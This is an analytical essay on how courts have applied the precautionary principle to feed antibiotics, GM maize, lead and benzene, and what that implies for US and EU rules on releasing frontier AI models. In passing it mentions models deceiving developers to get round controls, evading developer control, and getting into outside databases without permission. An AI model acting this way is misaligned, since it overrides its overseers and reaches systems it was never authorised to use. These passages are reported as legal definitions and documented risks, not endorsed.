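# How courts have applied the precautionary principle, and what that implies for rules on releasing frontier AI models

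## Precaution in law and the rules on releasing frontier AI models

Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a serious danger without scientific certainty about it. On a stricter reading, the government may not use that uncertainty as a reason not to act. West German officials named the idea *Vorsorgeprinzip* in their environmental policy of the 1970s, and it then spread into treaties, food and medicines law, and court decisions on several continents. Courts have now spent about fifty years deciding when a government may restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. Legislators now face the same question about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Some legislators want a power to stop a company from releasing such a model because of what it might do.

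A dispute over animal feed shows how hard it is to decide whether to act before harm is proven. Farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make their animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, and that a closely related hospital drug would then stop working. Nobody had proved that this had harmed a patient, but in December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states pass EU laws, withdrew virginiamycin's authorisation. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued. The ban risked removing a lawful product on a guess, but waiting for proof risked letting the resistance spread until a ban came too late. The EU's court upheld the ban in 2002, and lawyers still treat the judgment as the leading case.

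### Permission and obligation

Most courts start from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is narrower than the principle's reputation suggests. The threatened damage must be serious or irreversible, and a good deal of later litigation is about how much evidence establishes a threat. The measures must also be cost-effective, a condition that the principle's enthusiasts tend to leave out. The Declaration is a statement of principle and does not bind states as a treaty would.

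Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is binding. It makes the precautionary principle a foundation of EU environmental policy, alongside the polluter-pays principle, but does not define precaution or mention feed additives or medicines. EU judges filled these gaps, and by the end of 2002 they were treating precaution as a general principle of EU law that also covers public health and safety.

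Principle 15 bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action, but it does not require them to act. A minister who leaves a suspected pollutant alone because the budget has run out does not clearly violate it. Lawyers call this the weak version of the precautionary principle, though "permitting" is a more useful word, because it allows a government to act before harm is proven. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in 1998 when it upheld a ban on exports of British beef during the mad cow crisis, holding that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent.

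Other texts require precautionary action. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, provides that an activity should not go ahead where its possible harm to nature is not fully understood. The EU Court of Justice came close to this in a 2004 case about mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea. It held that under the EU's Habitats Directive, officials may license an activity in a protected site only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed.

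Who sues, and why, depends on whether the law permits precaution or requires it. If the law permits it, a company sues a regulator that has acted, and the regulator cites precaution in its defence. If the law requires it, a citizen or an environmental group sues a regulator that has not acted and asks the court to order it to act.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the requiring version, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Restrictions carry their own risks, so a rule that forbids every step with an uncertain danger also forbids the restrictions, leaving the regulator with nothing it may lawfully do. Defenders answer that the principle covers only serious or irreversible harm, and that a delay can usually be made up for but the extinction of a species cannot. This answer is reasonable for the Wadden Sea, where caution meant a smaller cockle catch,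 but weaker for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use the model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital could use it to find the flaws first. Withholding the model protects the hospital from one danger and exposes it to another, and a rule to be careful does not settle which is worse. The requiring version has worked best in statutes that name a single thing to protect, as the Habitats Directive does, and no release rule for AI has so simple an aim.

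### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Regulators split their work into two steps, which courts treat differently. Risk assessment is the scientific step of estimating how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. For the antibiotic virginiamycin, this meant asking whether and how often resistant bacteria pass from pigs and chickens to people, and what happens to a patient who carries them. Risk management is the political step of choosing how much of that risk to accept and what measure to take. Two governments can agree on the science and still choose different measures because one tolerates a risk that the other does not. The amount of risk a government tolerates defines its level of protection, which trade law leaves each state free to set.

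For AI developers and agencies, the equivalent of the first step is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as exploiting a software flaw without help. The evaluation does not by itself establish how likely anyone is to use the model that way or how much the model adds to tools that attackers already have, and it does not settle whether the public should accept the resulting risk.

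The European Commission tried to put the whole procedure in order in its *Communication on the precautionary principle*, published in February 2000. The Commission was then under pressure from trading partners, the United States above all, who suspected that "precaution" was a polite name for keeping out foreign beef. The Communication is guidance, without the force of law, but EU judges have drawn on it ever since. Before acting, officials should identify a potentially dangerous effect and carry out as complete a scientific evaluation as the data allow. Any measure they then take should meet six criteria:

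- Proportionality: the measure should fit the chosen level of protection. A total ban is sometimes right and often excessive, and officials should not aim at zero risk, which hardly exists.
- Non-discrimination: comparable situations get the same treatment. A regulator that holds back one company's model needs a reason for letting a rival's equally capable one go out.
- Consistency: the measure should resemble those that officials have already taken in similar areas where the science is more complete.
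- Costs and benefits: officials should compare acting with not acting, and count more than money.
- Review: the measure stays open to change as new scientific data come in.
- Responsibility for producing evidence: it should be clear who has to supply the studies that would settle the matter.

Without the last two, a temporary ban adopted for lack of evidence can become permanent, because nobody has a duty to gather the missing evidence.

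### Who decides these cases

Courts have different powers in precaution cases. The EU courts in Luxembourg, the General Court and above it the Court of Justice, can annul an EU measure, as Pfizer requested. They also answer national judges' questions about what EU law allows.

Only governments can bring complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a company has to persuade its own government to bring one. Most of the WTO's precaution cases fall under the SPS Agreement, its treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health measures. If a WTO panel finds that an import ban breaks the treaty, it can recommend that the losing government bring the ban into line, but it cannot strike the ban down. If the government refuses, the WTO can authorise the complaining government to retaliate, usually with tariffs. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, has been unable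 to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing it.

States can take disputes over rivers, seas and fish to the International Court of Justice or the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, provided they have accepted jurisdiction. Both can order a state to restrict a disputed activity until the case is decided. In 1999 the tribunal ordered Japan, Australia and New Zealand to keep their catches of southern bluefin tuna to the last agreed levels, although their scientists disagreed about the state of the stock.

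National courts vary more. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, in Australia, can remake planning decisions on their merits. In 2006 it gave one of the most careful judicial accounts of the principle, in a dispute about radiation from a mobile phone mast. India's Supreme Court takes petitions directly from citizens and issues correspondingly broad orders. In 1996 it declared the precautionary principle part of Indian law in a case about pollution from tanneries in Tamil Nadu.

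American judges rarely mention the precautionary principle. They review whether an agency stayed within its statute and whether its reasoning was arbitrary, which raises much the same questions. In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol on evidence that suggested harm without proving it. Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the agency had not first found that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. Most frontier developers are American, so a dispute over a blocked model is most likely to be heard in a US court, where these two rulings will matter more than the Rio Declaration.

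### Disclosure duties

Release means making a model available outside its developer. The developer can give trusted access to a few vetted partners, offer a hosted service to the public, or publish open weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can download and which in practice cannot be recalled. As of December 2026, governments regulate release in three ways. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report certain things but leaves the release decision to the developer. A power to block lets the developer go ahead until an official intervenes. Prior authorisation, or licensing, bars release until an official approves it.

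All federal and state laws in the US written specifically for frontier safety, whether in force or awaiting their start date, fall into the category of disclosure duties. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the policy group Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees. It does not allow California officials to stop a release.

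New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 also forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators dropped the ban. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires AI developers to let an independent third party audit their safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that no other US jurisdiction required this at the time. An executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne reports that Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or rolled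 back legislation, while California, New York and Illinois did not.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls disclosure the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a reason closer to the precaution cases. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may act only after the harm has happened. SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence and letting government bodies check it.

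The state laws take up the last of the Commission's six criteria, responsibility for producing evidence, but attach no restriction to it. That gives a court applying the precautionary principle very little to review. But courts will judge any later restriction on the record built from the disclosures and incident reports, and that record has already begun to change. Ziosi and colleagues note that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. This change is important because courts have long refused to let a merely hypothetical risk justify a ban.

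### Powers to block

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more than disclosure. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They do not need a licence. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. How effective this power is will depend on the wording of the conditions for using it.

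Congress has enacted nothing comparable, though several bills have been drafted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they require of developers before that power applies.

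The FRONTIER Act would require the least. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that version would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one used only inside the company. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on the same subjects. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill also provided for a new Under Secretary, who would license independent verification organisations to check developers' work and write minimum requirements for their safety frameworks within 180 days. Its list of "critical safety incidents" included theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get round controls. Trahan has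 since revised the bill. The new text leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

The SAFE AI Act is tougher. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November that included civil penalties and what Jacobs called "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft that Hashim and colleagues examined, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's Center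 for AI Standards and Innovation could also cap how fast a company's models gain capability. The emergency power would take effect almost at once and most of the other provisions only after 18 months, which Hashim calls the bill's biggest problem. This order is also odd from a precautionary standpoint, because for a year and a half the government could halt models before the evaluation system that ought to inform a halt was fully running.

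Two other proposals are narrower or less advanced. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, July 2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported those terms in mid-September, relying on Reuters. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

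None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Meanwhile, federal officials who want to stop a release must use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models developed by Anthropic (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

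### Prior authorisation, on paper and in practice

Only one of the bills, the MONITOR Act, would create a full licensing system. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. An advanced model would need approval before release, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

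On paper, the administration has no licensing system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that the order sets up a classified benchmarking process, run by security agencies, to determine from a model's hacking ability whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order left officials to define that term by 1 August. Under a voluntary review, developers of covered models are then invited to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the order stops short of formal licensing and listed the gaps this leaves: a big developer may decline, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days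 may be too short to find the danger.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that quotes these statements, sees the episode as the moment when government approval of frontier releases became normal practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that the administration had still not published the framework that followed the executive order, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

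The licensing label fits the GPT-5.6 episode better than it fits the order. Whether a voluntary review amounts to a licence depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and OpenAI agreed, so the episode doesn't settle the question. The arrangement is hard to challenge in court because US courts generally review an agency's final decision. When a company grants a request, there is no decision to set aside, no published reasons to examine, and no plaintiff with much wish to sue. Whatever the merits of licensing, the MONITOR Act would at least give a dissatisfied developer a decision to challenge.

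Six companies have made further voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had set deadlines for an accord they signed with the White House in September. Each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the accord gives the government no power over model releases.

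### When a doctrine carries over

Courts developed their precautionary doctrines in cases about feed additives, beef, cockles and tuna. Each doctrine was workable because of certain conditions in the product, the science and the time available, so the fact that AI models also involve risk is not enough to make it apply to them. If the same conditions hold for AI models, the doctrine applies. If some are missing, it needs changing, and if it could not work without the missing condition, it fails.

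The required scientific assessment is possible for a frontier AI model, but it goes out of date in a way that a study of an antibiotic does not. Scientists could study virginiamycin because the molecule did not change between 1998 and 1999 and a laboratory with no ties to Pfizer could work on it. A developer can alter a model between the test and the release and again the week after, and outsiders usually test a hosted model on terms that the developer sets.

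Delay is also a problem. Pfizer waited from December 1998 until September 2002 for its judgment, which was still worth having because farmers would still have bought the product. A frontier model kept off the market for nearly four years would have lost its customers to better models by then. A judgment that late can correct the law for later companies, but it does not help the one that sued.

The answer can also depend on the kind of release. A fisheries regulator can close a fishing ground for a season, count the fish and reopen it, so a mistaken closure loses one season's catch, and a mistaken opening can often be corrected the next year. A hosted model is fairly similar, since the developer can cut off access and restore it, though it cannot undo what users did in the meantime. Open weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. A doctrine that relies on trying a measure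 and revising it may therefore suit hosted models but be useless for downloadable ones, even when the models are identical.

AI models meet some legal conditions as readily as chemicals do, including any requirement that the maker hold most of the evidence. Pfizer knew more about virginiamycin than the ministers who banned it, and OpenAI knows more about GPT-5.6 than the officials who asked it to wait.

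## How strong the signs of danger must be before a regulator may act

The precautionary principle lets a government act before it has proof of harm, but not without any evidence. Courts have had to decide how much evidence is enough, which lawyers call the threshold of risk. The threshold depends on how likely the harm appears at the time and how bad it would be. Most legal systems let one make up for the other, so a small chance of an epidemic can justify a restriction that the same chance of a headache cannot.

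Having enough evidence of danger is a separate requirement from doing the science well. If an excellent study finds that a product is nearly harmless, officials have no ground for a ban. Officials with real cause for alarm can still lose in court because they ignored their own experts. A company that sues will normally challenge the regulator on both points, since winning on either is usually enough.

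### The antibiotic in the pig feed

Denmark banned virginiamycin in animal feed before the EU did, and its officials relied mainly on a report from the Danish Veterinary Laboratory. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that the laboratory was worried about streptogramins, the family of antibiotics that includes virginiamycin, because bacteria that become resistant to one member of the family can also resist others. The laboratory admitted that Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins on people, so there was no "acute threat to public health". The danger was that doctors would need the drugs later and find that they no longer worked.

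The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion on the antibiotic virginiamycin. In July 1998 the committee answered that the drug posed no immediate risk in Denmark, and that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures for how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Days later the Danes presented a study on live rats as evidence that this transfer happens. The committee replied that the study added nothing new. In December the ministers departed from the committee's advice and banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, leaving four more on the market.

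By then the ministers knew of a hazard and a biological route by which it could reach people. Scientists had been warning about the practice since the 1970s, and in 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended ending it, either at once or gradually. But the ministers had no proof that antibiotics in feed had caused resistance in people, as the court's press release acknowledged (reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). They also had no estimate of how often antibiotics in feed would cause it.

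Pfizer told the Court of First Instance (now the EU's General Court) that the Council was seeking "zero risk" for political reasons. It also argued that the consequences would be minor even if resistance did pass to people. It said Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, newer antibiotics could replace the streptogramins, and the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weakened immune systems. The judges rejected these arguments. They said that the Council had to consider the whole EU, that doctors benefit from having several drugs to choose from, and that the vulnerability of patients with weak immune systems is a good reason to protect a drug. They also stressed that antibiotic resistance is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon".

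The court ruled that a regulator does not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real or that the harm would be serious. The precautionary principle applies only where scientists are uncertain, so it could never be used if courts required certainty. But a regulator may not base a ban on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture".

The court gave its reason for rejecting hypothetical risks as grounds for a ban in the same terms in Pfizer's case and in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), its ruling on the same day about another of the banned antibiotics. Nobody can prove that a feed additive carries no risk now and never will. If the bare possibility of harm were enough, officials could ban any additive they liked, and a system for authorising additives would have little point. The risk must therefore be "adequately backed up by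 the scientific data available at the time".

The court treated risk as a matter of probability. Between these limits, it left the Council, as a political body, to decide how likely a given harm must be before society should refuse to accept it. Officials may consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and how concrete the risk appears from the evidence. The judges checked only for a manifest error and found none.

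This is a generous test, though the Council had better evidence than the word "precaution" suggests. It could name the hazard, describe the route to harm, and cite some experimental support for the disputed step. The large gap in its evidence was the rate of transfer. The judgment is strong authority for acting without a numerical estimate of the risk, but it is much less help to a regulator that cannot explain how the harm would come about.

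The Council had needed even less evidence at an earlier stage. Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban until the trial, and the court's president refused in June 1999. *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests* (1999), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the president's reasoning that a transfer from animals to people was "not impossible", so the risk could not be ruled out. The president also found that Pfizer had not shown it would suffer irreparable damage in the meantime, and that public health came before economic interests. In 2002, the court required more than a risk that officials could not rule out. However, the interim ruling may be the only one that matters for a product with a short commercial life.

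### Products that have already passed a check

Italy has twice tested these limits in disputes over genetically modified maize. In the late 1990s, EU law let companies sell food made from a modified crop under a simplified procedure if a national assessment body found it "substantially equivalent" to ordinary food. Monsanto and other companies used the procedure for products such as cornflour made from two maize lines, Bt-11 and MON 810. In 2000 an Italian scientific institute found traces of protein from the inserted genes in the flour. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *The mere presence of residues of transgenic protein in novel foods* (2003), the institute did not think the traces posed any risk to health. Other Italian scientific bodies disagreed, and the government suspended sales that August.

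The companies challenged the suspension, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the judges repeated that a purely hypothetical risk cannot support a restriction. They added that a government's reasons "cannot be of a general nature", so unease about modified food as such would not be enough. But they held that Italy needed only evidence of "a specific risk" that these foods could involve, because the simplified procedure had included only a limited safety analysis and the suspension was temporary. The Italian court had to decide whether Italy had that evidence.

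In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for an emergency ban on growing MON 810 maize and sent studies by two Italian research bodies. The Commission saw no urgency but asked the European Food Safety Authority to check the studies. Italy went ahead with its own ban in July. In September the Authority reported that it had found no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Meanwhile, Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers with growing the maize, and the farmers argued that the ban was illegal.

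The emergency power applied only where it was "evident" that an authorised product was likely to pose a "serious risk". In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Italian court asked whether the precautionary principle could justify a ban when those conditions were not met, and the Court of Justice held that it could not. The Court read the conditions as requiring a significant risk that clearly jeopardises health or the environment, which a government had to establish with new evidence from reliable data. Judges may interpret the procedure in the light of precaution, but they may not use precaution to relax conditions set by the legislature. The ruling did not itself annul the Italian ban, which was a matter for the court in Udine.

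The judges justified the stricter standard on the ground that officials had already examined the product. General EU food law allows provisional measures once officials have identified a possible harm and uncertainty persists, because it also covers foods that no authority has ever examined. MON 810, by contrast, had been authorised since 1998. Together with the earlier Monsanto ruling, this suggests a sensible pattern in which the more carefully officials check a product before sale, the more evidence they need to restrict it afterwards. Virginiamycin is an apparent exception. It was also authorised, but the directive on feed additives allowed restrictions for "serious reasons concerning human health", which is easier to satisfy than "evident". Courts apply the general principle by default, but legislators can require stronger evidence.

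A licensing system makes it harder to put an AI model on the market, but under the reasoning in *Fidenato* it may also make it harder to take one off. Licensing may therefore not be the most cautious way to regulate AI, though it is usually seen that way. A developer whose model had passed an official review could argue, as the farmers did, that officials now needed new evidence of a clear danger. Legislators who want both a licence and an easy emergency stop should provide for both in the statute.

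### Lead in petrol and benzene at work

American judges have argued over much the same question when interpreting particular statutes. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl Corporation and other makers of lead additives sued, as did the refiners. Because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, the agency had no study showing that lead from petrol alone had made anyone ill.

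A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington first ruled for the companies, but the full court set that ruling aside and reheard the case, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). In March 1976 the full court upheld the lead limits by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, which can happen before anyone is hurt. He also reasoned that a small chance of a grave harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a lesser one.

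In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit majority did not look for one decisive study and allowed the agency to rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies". Several imperfect studies that point the same way make a conclusion more likely, even if none of them settles it. In 1977 Congress endorsed this approach and rewrote the Clean Air Act to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

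The Supreme Court required stronger evidence of danger in 1980, in a case about a different agency and statute. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut its limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia in workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million, but very little about workers at or below that level. For those workers, it relied on a general policy of assuming that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is safe and setting the lowest limit that industry can feasibly meet.

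In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four of the nine justices, reasoned that a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk, and that the agency had to find a significant risk to workers at the existing limit before tightening it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

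The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens did not say where between them the line falls. He wrote that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thinking supported them. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had handed too much of its own power to the agency. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the plurality was making workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The agency later estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers. In 1987, after a nine-year delay caused by the threshold, it again set the limit at 1 part per million.

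The lead and benzene rulings can be compatible, because the lead case was mainly about how strong the evidence of a danger must be, and the benzene case was mainly about how large the danger must be. Stevens's dislike of the "no safe level" policy also resembles the EU court's dislike of zero risk. But the EU court let the Council act without any estimate of the odds. The virginiamycin ban might well have failed the benzene test, because nobody in 1998 could have said whether a hospital patient's odds of harm were closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion.

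### A phone mast in Cheltenham

Uncertainty is not itself a sign of danger, though it is sometimes presented as one. An Australian judge addressed this mistake in 2006. The phone company Telstra wanted to improve poor mobile reception in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney, by putting two panel antennas on the roof of the local recreation club. Residents feared the radiation. Hornsby Shire Council refused permission against the advice of its own officers, and Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales.

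Chief Judge Brian Preston held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. Estcourt (2014), in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, quotes his explanation that these conditions are "cumulative", so uncertainty without a threat does not trigger the principle. If both are present, the evidentiary burden shifts to the developer, but any precaution must still be proportionate.

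The court found that Telstra's mast did not pose the threat required for the precautionary principle to apply. Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, report that the judge, Preston, accepted expert evidence that the emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council had relied mainly on the fears of residents who were not experts. Preston would consider public concern when judging how serious a threat was, along with the scale and duration of the possible damage and how easily it could be managed or reversed. But he found that the residents' concern had no rational basis in evidence, which he required.

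The two conditions have influenced other Australian courts, though federal judges have since read the principle more narrowly. In a 2023 case about a ring road, two of three appeal judges treated the words "postponing measures" in the federal environment statute as a further limit. Maddocks' *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023) explains that they thought a decision to approve or refuse a project does not postpone a protective measure, so the principle does not directly apply to it. The third judge saw no real difficulty in applying it. If a court took the majority's view of an AI licensing statute with the same wording, the principle would not directly apply to licensing decisions, even though it was meant to guide them.

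### Two AI laws measured against the cases

Read literally, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act oddly requires more evidence for the European Commission to ask for a safety fix than to ask for a model's removal. The Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to take measures to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A request for measures to reduce a risk also requires that an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", but the article does not repeat that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

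The legislators can hardly have intended that. A court applying the usual principles of EU law would probably expect at least a substantiated concern before it accepted a recall for safety reasons. This is close to the *Pfizer* requirement that scientific data back up the risk, but weaker than the *Fidenato* requirement that the risk be "evident". An intermediate standard makes sense because the stricter *Fidenato* standard rests on prior EU approval, and no EU authority approves these models before they go on sale. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health, safety and security, so the Commission need not wait for an attack.

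California's SB 53 uses a threshold for a different purpose. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" determines only what large developers have to assess and disclose. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things in that incident:

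- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that is already public in much the same form, so it addresses marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do.

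SB 53 is precise about severity but vague about probability, whereas the benzene plurality focused mainly on probability. SB 53's single-incident rule also excludes harm spread over many incidents. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold. The harm from virginiamycin would not have qualified either, because resistant infections would have harmed patients gradually, in many hospitals. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step also arguably falls outside the definition, because the criminal is supplying human oversight. These gaps are tolerable in a disclosure law but would be serious in a law that let officials stop a release only when the definition was met.

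### Three claimed dangers

The evidence of danger is strongest for software exploitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, found in February that AI systems could discover software vulnerabilities and write malicious code. Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using such systems. The report could not determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

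In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and some critics suspected hype. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

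This claim passes the Pfizer test and would satisfy the Telstra requirement of a threat, because the hazard is specific, the route to harm is familiar, and researchers have measured the capability. The ruling on lead would also support a regulator who combined several imperfect evaluations. The benzene test is harder to meet, because a regulator would have to show that this model's release creates a significant risk, and most of the danger from AI-assisted hacking would exist without it. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the release adds danger largely by giving attackers the ability several months earlier. That could still be significant, since hospitals and power companies need months to repair their systems, but nobody has estimated how likely that harm is.

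**Help with biological weapons** is harder to judge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That resembles the reasoning in Pfizer's interim hearing, where it was enough that the risk could not be ruled out. A final judgment would require positive evidence, and the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) provides some. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on its practical questions about laboratory work.

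A model's ability to answer questions well does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the models were much weaker than those now available, so the trial is poor evidence that current models are safe.

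An EU court would probably let a regulator act on this record, because the harm could be enormous and irreversible and there is a plausible way it could happen. The reciprocal approach in the lead case supports the same conclusion. Whether the record meets the benzene test remains in dispute. The main barrier to causing the harm may be obtaining materials and acquiring manual skill, and no one has a defensible estimate of how far a model lowers that barrier.

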